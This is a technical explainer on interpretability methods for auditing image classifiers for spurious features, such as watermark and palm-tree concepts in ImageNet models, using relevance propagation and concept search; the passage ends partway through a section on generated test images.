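# Finding What Else in a Dataset a Model's Learned Concept Influences

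## What it means to search a dataset with one learned concept

Auditors use interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they work internally, to look for faults. Suppose an auditor finds that one part of an image classifier responds to watermarks, which have no bearing on what the photographs show. The auditor would then want to know where else that part acts, including how many classes of image it matters for and whether it responds to anything besides watermarks. A direct way to find out is to score every image in a dataset by that one learned feature and look at the highest-scoring images.

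Irrelevant cues of this kind are common. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe networks built to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays that learned to identify which hospital system took the scan, because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review, also lists background textures in photographs and noise specific to one sensor. Clever Hans was a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

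### Layers, channels and concepts

An image network is a stack of layers. The bottom layer takes in pixels, each later layer takes in the output of the layer below, and the top layer gives one score per class, such as "safe" or "remote control". In a convolutional network, a common design for images, every layer holds a set of pattern detectors called filters or channels. Each channel slides over the whole image and produces a number, called an activation, at every position. The activation is higher where the channel's pattern matches better.

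A concept is a property of the input, such as white lettering, that some part of the model responds to. Several channels may respond to the same property, as Pahde and colleagues note, and a single channel may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated properties. Researchers often treat one channel as carrying one concept, which is convenient but not always right.

One remedy is a concept vector. The largest activation of each of a layer's $m$ channels on an image gives a point in $m$-dimensional space. A linear classifier is fitted to separate the points for images with the concept from the points for images without it, and its weights give a direction that represents the concept. A single channel is the special case where the vector has a one in that channel's place and zeros elsewhere. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes three problems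 with concept vectors, which are inconsistency across layers, entanglement with other concepts, and dependence on where the concept appears in the image. For example, an auditor searching with a "watermark" vector that is partly a "white background" vector would find the wrong images.

Fitting a concept vector requires labelled examples, but training a sparse autoencoder does not. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a training objective with two terms. The reconstruction term penalises lists that lose information, and the sparsity term penalises using many small entries at once. Researchers then interpret each entry as a concept. However, if two features always occur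 together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. This matters for spurious features because a watermark that appeared on every photograph of a carton and nowhere else might never get its own entry.

### Heatmaps and relevance

A heatmap colours the pixels of an image by how much each one contributed to an output. One widely used way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation, which begins with the score of a single class, treats that score as an amount of relevance, and distributes it backwards through the network. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, then $i$ receives from $j$ the share

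$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

A unit that supplied three quarters of the input to $j$ receives three quarters of $j$'s relevance. Each unit adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above, and the total stays the same down to the pixels. A pixel or channel with negative relevance counts as evidence against the class.

An ordinary heatmap combines everything the network detected. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) changed the backward pass so that relevance flows only through a chosen channel. This produces a concept-conditional heatmap, which shows the regions that contributed to one class through one concept.

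### What "what else" can mean

The auditor's question has more than one reading, and each calls for a different computation.

A search can look for other classes that use the concept. Achtibat and colleagues call this an inverse search. They started from a filter that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe, then looked for other classes where the same filter had high relevance. These included "mop" and "can opener."

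Or the auditor may want to know which other input features trigger the concept. The filter from the safe photograph also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads. Whiskers and threads are valid evidence for those classes, so anyone who deleted the filter after reading only the list of classes could harm correct predictions.

A concept can also feed into another concept, which is different from co-activation, where both are merely active on the same image. Achtibat and colleagues took a channel that they labelled "animal on branch" and traced its relevance into lower layers for a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. The relevance went to channels for horizontal wood, brown, knobby shapes, colourful feathers and threads. Counting co-activations would have shown that these channels are active together, but not that this network builds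 its "animal on branch" concept partly from textures.

### Presence, use and dependence

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it links the label to a feature other than those the designer intended to be relevant to the task. The running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often in the real world, so the background correlates with the label. A photographer's signature that happened to appear only on the waterbird pictures would also correlate with the label, but because of how someone gathered the pictures. Both correlations are spurious if the task is to judge the bird. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because the definition depends on the task and not on the correlation's strength. If the task were to sort the pictures by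 habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage would be the spurious feature. A concrete spurious feature in the data, such as the signature, is called an artifact.

None of this is evidence about the model yet, because a spurious correlation can be present in the training data without the model basing its decisions on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the word "shortcut" only when the model does. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, showed the difference with handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they made a copy of the dataset in which that digit had a one-in-five chance of appearing in a distinctive colour, and they trained a separate small network on each copy. Then they coloured every digit in the validation set. The networks scored 98 to 99 percent on clean images. When everything was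 coloured, the networks for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9 fell below 30 percent and tended to classify images as the digit that had been coloured in training. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned to associate the colour with their digit, if at all, although it had been added at the same rate in their training data.

A unit can be active on an image without influencing the model's output. Achtibat and colleagues examined four filters that respond to buttons or keys in a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a thousand classes in its standard version. All four are active on a photograph of a remote control, but their relevance to the class "remote control" differs. The two filters for round buttons have positive relevance, a filter for keyboard layouts has negative relevance, and filter 446 has none, though it matters for "typewriter keyboard". A unit contributes its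 activation times the weight that connects it to the next layer, so an activation of 5 with a weight of 0 contributes nothing. In a deep network, effects that cancel across many layers can have the same result. An auditor who ranked images by the activation of filter 446 might therefore find many remote controls and wrongly conclude that the filter helps the network recognise them.

Relevance is better evidence that the model used a concept, but it only divides up a score the network has already produced, so it does not show what the network would have done without the concept. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the filters that responded to the watermark on the safe, they found that the filters had helped the prediction without being decisive, so the model had used the concept but its prediction did not depend on it. Showing that a concept is present requires looking at the data,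 showing that the model used it requires relevance or a similar measure, and showing that the prediction depended on it requires an experiment.

### The procedure in six steps

Published searches differ in their details, but most of them amount to the following.

1. Choose the concept and the layer. Pahde and colleagues compared the options on medical datasets with known artifacts and found that concept vectors generally retrieved the affected images better than the best single channel did. The layer mattered as well: vectors from late layers could pick out X-rays with a pacemaker, while vectors from early layers failed.

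2. Score every sample. With a concept vector $h$ and a sample's activations $a(x)$, the score is the projection $s(x) = h^\top a(x)$. Putting relevances in place of activations ties the score to one chosen class. For a single channel one can add up the values over all image positions, which favours images that show the concept in several places, or take the maximum, which favours one strong match.

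3. Rank the samples class by class. The highest-ranked ones are the reference samples, and they are what a person will use to decide what the concept is. Under relevance scoring the same channel can have quite different reference samples for different classes.

4. Locate the concept in the input with a concept-conditional heatmap. These maps can be patchy. Pahde and colleagues inserted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, into skin images and found that the maps overlapped poorly with the true area, because the networks mostly responded to the circle's border.

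5. Inspect the results. Odd behaviour may be legitimate and merely rare, so in medicine this takes someone with clinical knowledge. The same person can correct wrong labels among the high scorers, refit the concept vector, and go back to step 2.

6. Test by intervention. Ablate the concept by removing its contribution inside the network, or edit the artifact into or out of the image, and record how the class scores move. Methods that correct the model start from here.

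A high score in step 2 is a poor guide to what will happen in step 6. Much of the evidence for this comes from work on steering, or turning a sparse-autoencoder feature up or down to change what a model does. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that picking the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour was not the best way to change that behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features by their effect on the output instead, and discarding the low-scoring features improved steering in two Gemma 2 language models. The same split is visible in the weights, from which *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separately identifies the words a feature recognises and the words it pushes the model towards.

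Ablating a feature can change the model's output a lot while revealing very little about any particular concept. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features chosen for their large ablation effects often depend on the random seed of the autoencoder's training run, because they mainly reconstruct one dominant direction in the activations. It is worth retraining the autoencoder with a different seed to check that the feature reappears.

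### Clustering whole heatmaps

Before concept-conditional heatmaps existed, researchers searched whole datasets for artifacts using ordinary heatmaps, which mix all the concepts together. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced one such method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and groups them with spectral clustering, which links similar items in a graph and finds groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix describing that graph. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups. A person then judges whether each group represents a sensible way of recognising the class.

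The best-known case in "Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn" is an older, non-neural classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for "horse" fell into four groups. One centred on horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two, one for portrait-format images and one for landscape, centred on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the prediction considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The method also showed that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the image borders to make the pictures square, which people had missed when they went through the heatmaps by hand.

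Activations take less compute to obtain than heatmaps, but searching them can miss ordinary artifacts, which is a reason to cluster heatmaps instead. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane images in another dataset and searched the network's activations for outliers. The search did barely better than chance. It worked perfectly when they put the patch on images of other things and falsely labelled those "airplane", because the patch was then the only sign of the label. An ordinary artifact appears alongside good evidence for the class, so the images that contain it do not stand out.

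The same group applied the heatmap method to ImageNet and ranked classes by a separability score, which measures how cleanly a class's heatmaps split into clusters. Classes with high scores often contained artifacts, but a low score didn't guarantee that a class was free of them. A well-separated cluster also didn't always indicate an artifact. For "swimming trunks", the two most separable clusters showed valid swimming trunks, and the suspicious cluster, which showed male upper bodies, ranked third.

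Clustering works less well when an artifact's position varies between images. Pahde and colleagues found that skin images containing rulers were scattered when compared by pixel heatmaps, and grouped together only when compared by relevances from an inner layer. The split of the horse tags into two groups may reflect the same weakness, presumably because the tag appears in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. The method also examines only one class at a time. In the class "carton", Anders and colleagues found a watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right of the images, and noticed that it also appeared outside that class. Finding the other classes that the watermark affects requires holding the watermark fixed and varying the class.

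## A watermark filter in an ImageNet classifier

Achtibat and colleagues ran this kind of search on VGG-16, an image network with thirteen convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. They used a copy pretrained on ImageNet from a public software library. Their work appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

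An ordinary heatmap of the safe photograph highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the watermark was. It didn't show which channels had detected the watermark or which other classes those channels affected. The researchers traced the watermark to particular channels using a method they called Concept Relevance Propagation. They then used another method, Relevance Maximization, to rank other images by how much those channels contributed to the class scores.

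### Dividing up a class score

Suppose unit $i$ has activation $a_i$, and a weight $w_{ij}$ connects it to unit $j$ in the next layer. Unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, which sums its contributions to get $z_j$ and outputs $a_j = \sigma(z_j)$. In VGG-16, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation runs backwards over the same connections, with unit $i$ receiving the share $z_{ij}/z_j$ of the relevance $R_j$. These shares add up to one for each unit $j$, which is why the total stays the same from one layer to the next:

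$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j .$$

This equality, called conservation, is exact only for the basic rule. Many units also add a constant, the bias, to their sum, and the bias's share of the relevance is not passed to the lower layer. Software usually also adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero, which loses a little more relevance.

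For example, a made-up classifier has two channels just below the class scores, one for watermarks and one for shape. On a photograph of a safe, the watermark channel has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the class "safe", while the shape channel has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5. Multiplying activation by weight gives contributions of 2 and 3, so the score for "safe" is 5, and 40 percent of it comes from the watermark channel. On a photograph of a puma, the whiskers raise the watermark channel's activation to 6, but its weight to the class "puma" is only 0.1, so its relevance there is 0.6.

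### Letting one channel through

A heatmap for one class already relies on a mask, since all the other classes start with zero relevance. Concept Relevance Propagation adds masks inside the network. The rule becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j ,$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. A channel in a convolutional layer has one unit for every image position, and the mask treats all of them alike. Layers without a mask pass everything on.

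Relevance can flow through any of the channels that a mask selects in a layer, but when several layers have masks, it must pass through all of the masks. A map for the class "safe" and channel 361 therefore leaves out what channel 361 contributes to other classes and what the other channels in its layer contribute to "safe".

In the made-up example, the mask blocks the 3 units of relevance that belong to the shape channel, and the pixel values in the heatmap add up to 2. This sum is a better guide to a channel's importance than the heatmap's colours are. On a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that fur contributed more to the class "dog" than the eye did. The ordinary heatmap made the eye look more important because its relevance was concentrated in a few very bright pixels.

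The sum also works for part of a picture. The relevance that a channel draws from a region $I$ is

$$R_I(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{i \in I} R_i(x \mid \theta),$$

where $x$ is the image and $\theta$ stands for the chosen class and channel. The researchers picked out the area of the watermark, compared the channels of a layer called features.30 on this measure, and found 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 at the top. The paper's supplement gives a different order with 454 first, but 361 comes second in both lists. Several channels evidently share the work of detecting the watermark, so a search with channel 361 alone could miss images where the others do most of it.

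The backward pass can also start at the channel itself, with the channel's activation as the initial relevance. The resulting map shows what the channel responds to regardless of class, whereas a map that starts from a class score shows where the channel helped or hurt that class. An auditor can compare the two maps to distinguish the presence of a concept from the model's use of it.

### Ranking images by relevance

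Researchers usually work out what a channel has learned by Activation Maximization. Some generate synthetic images that excite the channel as strongly as possible, and others pick out the images in a dataset with the highest activation. Relevance Maximization selects from a dataset too, but by relevance. Adding up over a channel's positions, the two scores are

$$T_{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{\text{rel}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta).$$

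In the made-up example, the puma ranks first by activation (6 to 4), but the safe ranks first by relevance (2 to 0.6) because the weight between the watermark channel and "puma" is small.

Interactions between channels can have a similar effect. Suppose a unit computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. An image with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 6$ produces an output of zero, so neither input receives any relevance through this unit, although both are highly active. An image with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ produces an output of 1. If the unit's relevance is also 1, then $x_1$ receives 2 and $x_2$ receives −1. Ranking the two images by the activation of $x_1$ would put the first one ahead, even though $x_1$ receives relevance through this unit only in the second.

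Achtibat and colleagues measured the correlation between activation and relevance in a ResNet, a network with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. Across the units of one channel, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.11. For a single strongly active unit, the correlation across images was 0.55. Activation is therefore some guide to relevance, as the formula would suggest, but not a good enough one to replace it.

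Ranking images by relevance instead of activation can change what a channel appears to be for. Channel 350 in another layer of VGG-16 is polysemantic and responds to both cars and coarse patterns. It activated most strongly on brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. Its relevance was highest for "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", which suggests that the network mostly uses the pattern detector for reptile skin. On the alligator picture ranked highest by relevance, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1 percent of the total absolute relevance. On the ambulance picture ranked highest by activation, it was 27th, with 0.8 percent.

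Relevance also gave steadier results than activation when the researchers changed how they combined the values within a channel. One channel's reference samples had a maritime theme under three of the four scoring methods, but maximum activation mostly selected dogs' legs with long fur. Across the channels of VGG-16, the images chosen by sum and by maximum overlapped more on average for relevance than for activation. This stability favours relevance, but it does not prove that relevance selects the right images. The researchers concede that it is hard to measure which selection explains a concept better.

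The ranking tends to favor images that the network classified confidently, because the backward pass starts from the class score and every relevance value in an image scales with that score. Achtibat and colleagues consider this helpful when the images resemble the training data. When they added outside images to the search, they divided each relevance value by the total absolute relevance in its layer. This brought more of the outside images into the ranking, but it also stopped filtering out images the network was unsure about. For an auditor, the bias toward confident predictions means that a watermark that weakly influences an uncertain prediction could appear far down the list.

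Searching a whole dataset this way takes little computing time. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where much of the team worked, describes a preprocessing stage that a user runs once, followed by a quick computation for each prediction of interest. Preprocessing requires one forward and one backward pass per image, which gives the values for all channels at once. For the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and all thirteen convolutional layers, ranking took 27 minutes on one graphics card and 21 minutes on a faster one. Preparing masked versions of the reference samples took another 50 minutes on the first card and 28 on the second. Explaining a single picture then took less than a second.

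Ranking time grows in proportion to the number of images. At the same speed, ranking the roughly 1.3 million images in the ImageNet training set would take between nine and twelve hours.

### From the safe to the other classes

The reference samples ranked highest by activation for channel 361 made it look like a detector of thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. The other channels that had responded to the watermark also showed no hint of watermarks in their most strongly activating images. The samples ranked highest by relevance for channel 361, however, mostly contained written characters. An auditor who had looked only at activations would have had little reason to suspect an artifact.

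The researchers then ran the inverse search with channel 361. *Concept-Level Explainable AI* (Samek, 2023), a set of lecture slides by a co-author of the method, calls this step "Concept-based Reverse Search". Besides "mop" and "can opener", the search found similar watermarks in pictures from classes including "whistle", "screw" and "mosquito net". Most of these objects have little in common, so nobody would have guessed the list from the labels. The watermark is in a delicate white font that is easy to miss, which may be why the people who checked the dataset didn't notice it.

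The researchers made concept-conditional heatmaps for channel 361 and each image's true class to see what the channel contributed in each class. The relevance fell on the lettering in the contaminated classes, on the whiskers in images of pumas, and on the web in images of spider webs.

These heatmaps are useful evidence, but they are not fully independent of the search because both come from the same relevance calculation. A person looking at them adds the judgement that the highlighted area contains lettering, which supports the claim that the displayed images have watermarks and that the channel responds to them.

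Achtibat and colleagues report neither the search's precision (the share of high-ranking images that contain a watermark) nor its recall (the share of all watermarked images that rank high). Measuring recall would require marking every watermark in the dataset, or in a random sample of it, by hand, including the ones that the network ignored. Without that, the classes they name are confirmed examples of contamination, but its full extent is unknown. A class missing from the list could still contain watermarks that affect the network's output mainly through channels 203 or 454, or that the network doesn't use at all.

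The heatmaps also depend on which class the relevance is computed for. Those for channel 361 used each image's true class, so they show where lettering helped the network reach the right answer. An auditor may be more worried about images of other things that the network classifies as safes because they have a watermark. Finding those requires computing relevance for the class "safe" on images that don't show safes, which the method allows because a user can condition it on any class.

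A search for the highest relevance also misses classes for which a concept has negative relevance, meaning that it counts against them. In a network that Achtibat and colleagues trained to sort faces into male and female, channels for shirt collars had negative relevance for "female" on a picture of a woman in a collared shirt, though the network still classified her correctly. An auditor would have to check the bottom of the ranking as well as the top to find cases like this.

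### Switching channels off

Achtibat and colleagues took the 20 channels with the most relevance in the watermark area, set their outputs to zero one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in the four classes it had rated highest. They found that the watermark contributed to the "safe" prediction but did not decide it.

The made-up example shows why a large share of relevance is compatible with this result. The watermark channel's share is 40 percent, and removing the channel lowers the score for "safe" from 5 to 3. The answer is still "safe" if the next-best class scores 2, but it changes if that class scores 4.

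One photograph is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the network works correctly on safes without watermarks. They report no such test for the mops, whistles or can openers, where the network may have less other evidence to use without the lettering. Because they removed 20 channels, the test on the safe doesn't isolate the effect of channel 361.

Other artifacts in the same paper affected predictions more. On a picture of a surfer labelled "swimming trunks", switching off the channels that responded to bare skin quickly reduced the network's confidence in the label. In a separate experiment, inserting the activations of a coloured plaster could change the predicted diagnosis of a skin lesion. An artifact's high relevance was not enough to predict which of these outcomes would follow.

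The researchers also ran a more general test, without watermarks, of whether relevance identifies the channels that matter to a classification. They drew 250 random images that a VGG-16 classified with more than 50 percent confidence. For each image, they ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by relevance and removed them in order, starting with the most relevant. On average, removing 14 channels cut the confidence by 85 percent, 16 by 90 percent, and 20 by 95 percent.

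They also removed the channels in the opposite order. The network stayed confident through most of the process, and its confidence fell below 15 percent of the starting value only when removal reached the last four channels. This is partly because channels with negative relevance come first in this order, and removing evidence against a class usually makes the network more confident in it.

These large differences are good evidence that the top of the ranking contains channels that the prediction depends on. But the relevance percentages don't predict how much confidence will fall when channels are removed. It took 58 channels to account for 85 percent of the relevance, while removing only 14 eliminated 85 percent of the confidence.

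In lower layers, removing the most relevant channels still caused large drops in confidence, but confidence fell more slowly, perhaps because many classes share simple features such as edges and because other channels can replace the removed ones. In a ResNet, some layers hardly mattered. One layer received about 0.6 percent of the relevance on average, and the network kept over 80 percent of its confidence with every channel in that layer switched off. Another layer received about half of the relevance, and removing its channels had a strong effect. It makes sense to check how much a layer matters before searching it, since a concept in a layer that the network mostly bypasses is unlikely to affect many predictions.

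The removal test compares many channels on the same image, whereas the reverse search compares many images on the same channel. A method could be good at finding the most important channels in each image and still be poor at judging whether channel 361 matters more for a mop than for a whistle, especially since differences in overall confidence affect comparisons between images. A direct test of the search would remove channel 361 from images throughout its ranking and check whether the high-ranking ones lost more of their class score. It would also help to include a ranking by activation, which takes less compute, because the removal test compared the relevance ranking only with its own reverse and so doesn't show how much better relevance is than activation.

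### Doubts about the relevance scores

How faithfully the scores reflect what the network computes is open to dispute. Achtibat and colleagues defend relevance propagation by citing the removal test and earlier work on compressing networks, which used relevance to decide which parts of a network to remove. They also rely on conservation when they treat the sum of a concept's relevance as its impact on the prediction.

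Conservation is weaker support than it may seem, because the rule guarantees it. Many ways of dividing up a score would conserve the total, including some that ignore the network altogether. For example, in the first convolutional layer, the researchers split each unit's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of weights or activations, to produce smoother heatmaps. This conserves the total, but the fine detail of the heatmap no longer reflects what the first layer computed.

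The other convolutional layers use a rule that counts only positive contributions. Suppose a unit receives 3 from one channel and −2 from another, so its output is 1, and its relevance is also 1. The basic rule gives the channels relevances of 3 and −2, while the positive-only rule gives them 1 and 0. The positive-only rule therefore gives no relevance to a channel whose removal would triple the unit's output. Three convolutional layers lie between features.30 and the fully connected layers, so relevance passes through this rule several times before it reaches channel 361. The main figures from the removal test come from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, which relevance reaches after passing only through the fully connected layers, where the rule is close to the basic one.

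Using the positive-only rule many times in a row could make the heatmaps for different classes or channels look more alike than they should. Each step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and long products of such matrices tend to produce much the same pattern whatever the starting relevance. How serious this is depends on the network and the number of layers. One way to check is to compare heatmaps before and after scrambling the weights of the upper layers.

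In deep networks, the basic rule behaves much like multiplying each input by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Gradients in very deep networks are noisy, and Achtibat and colleagues warn that the resulting scores may not be meaningful. They therefore combine several rules, which produces cleaner heatmaps, though not necessarily more accurate ones.

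Relevance scores also depend partly on how a network is written, so two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different scores. The VGG-16 with channel 361 contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values of each channel. Folding that rescaling into the weights of a neighbouring layer changes the heatmaps but not the predictions. The researchers sensibly do the folding first, because earlier work found that it improved explanations.

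In Achtibat and colleagues' own study of black image borders, ordinary heatmaps sometimes put a disproportionate amount of relevance on the border for a network that barely used it. The researchers agree with earlier work that a single heatmap may be misleading, and they argue for splitting it up by concept. This helps a reader see what the network detected in a highlighted area, but it can't correct relevance that the underlying rule put in the wrong place, because Concept Relevance Propagation relies on that rule's assumptions.

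The finding about channel 361 still holds, because the lettering is visible in the pictures, the channel responds to it, and the heatmaps place the channel's relevance on the lettering in multiple classes. The objections apply more to fine comparisons, such as the exact order of the classes or the claim that a channel with twice the relevance matters twice as much. VGG-16 may also have been a favourable choice, since the researchers say that in their experience concepts are more distinct in such networks than in ResNets.

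### Why deleting the channel is risky

The obvious repair would be to delete channel 361, but that would also remove whatever it contributes to classifying pumas and spider webs. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only particular classes instead. Samek leaves open whether to change the network globally or separately for each outcome.

In the made-up example, deleting the watermark channel lowers the score for "safe" by 2 and the score for "puma" by 0.6. Setting only the weight between the channel and "safe" to zero also lowers the score for "safe" by 2, but doesn't change the score for "puma". In VGG-16, channel 361 is several layers below the class scores, and its output mixes with that of many other channels before reaching them, so there is no single weight to change.

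The case for caution is clearest for polysemantic channels. Deleting channel 350 because of what it does with cars, for instance, could affect the recognition of alligators. Channel 361 is less clearly polysemantic. Whiskers, threads and white lettering all consist of thin pale strokes, so it may detect one simple pattern that is useful for several purposes. Deleting it would be risky even then, because a channel that responds to only one thing can still have legitimate uses that its reference samples for a single class won't show.

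Class-specific correction also has a difficulty, because it assumes that the network's use of lettering within a class is entirely spurious. A safe might have the maker's name on its door, which would be reasonable evidence for the network to use. Removing the influence of channel 361 on "safe" could discard this evidence along with the watermark, so someone would need to look at the heatmaps within the class before deciding.

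The harm to pumas and spider webs is a prediction from relevance scores. The researchers switched off watermark channels on the photograph of the safe, but they don't report doing so on a puma or a spider web. VGG-16 has plenty of other evidence for a puma, so losing one channel might make no difference. Measuring every class's accuracy before and after deleting channel 361 would show whether the harm occurs.

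## Palm trees, people and watermarks in the recognition of oxen

Achtibat and colleagues found channel 361 only because the photograph of a safe they were examining happened to have a watermark across it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a more deliberate way to search. An auditor types "watermark" and gets back the channels that respond to watermarks. The same method picks out channels that match nothing on a list of expected concepts, which is how the researchers learned that an ImageNet classifier was using palm trees to recognise oxen.

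The classifier was a ResNet50v2, a 50-layer ResNet trained for 600 passes through the data, compared with 90 for an older version of the same network. Its last feature layer, directly before the class scores, has 2,048 channels, which the researchers call neurons.

### Turning neurons into searchable vectors

SemanticLens needs a second network that compares pictures with words. The best-known such network is CLIP, which learned from captioned images to convert pictures and text into vectors of the same length. A picture of a palm tree and the words "palm tree" get vectors that point in similar directions. Dreyer and colleagues used Mobile-CLIP, a lighter version.

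They first collected the $m$ images in a dataset $D$ that activated each neuron $k$ most strongly on average over all image positions, usually with $m = 30$. An image that activates a palm tree neuron may also show a beach and a hotel, so they computed a heatmap for the neuron with Concept Relevance Propagation and cropped the image to the area where the heatmap exceeded 1 percent of its peak. This gives a set of examples for the neuron:

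$$E_k = \{\, \text{crop}_k(x) : x \in \text{top}_m(k, D) \,\}.$$

Next, they passed every crop through the embedding model $F$ and averaged the results:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x).$$

Averaging weakens whatever differs between the crops and keeps what they share. Each neuron now has one vector, and a text query $p$ has a vector $\vartheta_p$ in the same space. The cosine similarity $s$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1:

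$$s(u, v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The score of neuron $k$ for the query is

$$a_k(p) = s(\vartheta_p, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_\varnothing, \vartheta_k),$$

where $\vartheta_\varnothing$ is the vector of an empty prompt. The researchers put each query into phrases such as "an image of a close up of" something, and the empty prompt is the same phrase with nothing filled in. Subtracting its score matters because some neurons have vectors that lie close to almost any text of that form. Suppose neuron A has a similarity of 0.27 to "watermark" and 0.26 to the empty prompt, while neuron B has 0.24 and 0.19. Neuron A would come first on raw similarity, but neuron B comes first after the subtraction, by 0.05 to 0.01.

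### Searching by text

The query "watermark" returned neurons that respond to watermarks and to other text laid over images. For "person", the two best matches were a neuron for hijabs and a neuron for dark skin. The researchers then used relevance to find which classes these neurons affected, and one was "steel drum", which the neuron for dark skin affected. They accept that a network may reasonably have specialised neurons for different groups of people, but regard using the neuron for dark skin to recognise steel drums as a possible fairness problem.

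A text search often returns a group of neurons. For example, 146 neurons in the last layer of the ResNet50v2 matched "dog" better than any other label. An auditor can take all the neurons that match "watermark" and look up the classes for the whole group, which is not possible with a search that uses only channel 361.

The auditor still has to think of the right word, though, and few people auditing a detector of oxen would type "palm tree".

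### Neurons that matched nothing on the list

Dreyer and colleagues therefore also worked in the other direction, starting from a list of concepts that one might expect a network to use for oxen, including horns, hooves, breeds, ploughing and grasslands. They gave each neuron the best-matching label from the list, but left it unlabeled if no label matched better than the empty prompt by at least a small margin. Then they set aside the neurons with little relevance to the class "ox" and considered any remaining neuron without a label worth examining.

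The procedure also reveals gaps in what a network has learned. For example, no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, which suggested to the researchers that more training images of these breeds might help.

They inspected the unlabelled neurons by hand and found three that responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. They traced each neuron to a correlation in the dataset and listed other classes for which it was highly relevant.

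| What the neuron responds to | Where it comes from in the ox pictures | Other classes it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Indian people | farmers ploughing with oxen | butcher shop, scale, rickshaw |
| Palm trees | trees in the background | thatch, bell cote, swim trunk |
| Watermarks | text laid over the picture | Lakeland terrier, bulletproof vest, safe |

The appearance of "safe" in the last row supports the earlier finding about channel 361, because it comes from a different network trained on the same photographs. The watermarks are in the ImageNet photographs, and at least two networks learned to use them.

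The other rows need more care. People make thatch from palm leaves, so a palm neuron could be picking up valid evidence for "thatch". A rickshaw often has a person pulling it, so a person is reasonable evidence for "rickshaw", but the person's ethnicity is not. It is harder to think of a good reason for a neuron that responds to Indian people to affect "butcher shop" or "scale". Many of the photographs in those classes presumably came from Indian markets.

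Relevance is easier to interpret here than for channel 361. These neurons feed directly into the class scores, so a neuron's relevance is close to its activation times its weight, and the doubts about passing relevance backwards through many layers mostly don't apply. But the researchers ranked neurons by their highest relevance on any test image of the class, so a neuron that was highly relevant for one of the class's 50 images in ImageNet's validation set would rank high even if it was irrelevant for the other 49.

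They also traced relevance one layer further down and found that a neuron labelled "long fur" relied partly on a grass concept, so it evidently responds to long-furred animals on green grass rather than to fur alone. A label can therefore look valid even when the neuron depends partly on the background. The preprint gives this neuron the same number as the neuron for Indian people, which is either a misprint or a sign that one neuron has both meanings.

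### Pictures with everything except the ox

To see whether these features could affect the network's output, Dreyer and colleagues used a test from Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues, who had studied spurious features in ImageNet in 2023. Dreyer's team used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, to produce images with spurious features but no ox. They then compared the network's "ox" scores on these images with its scores on real photographs of oxen.

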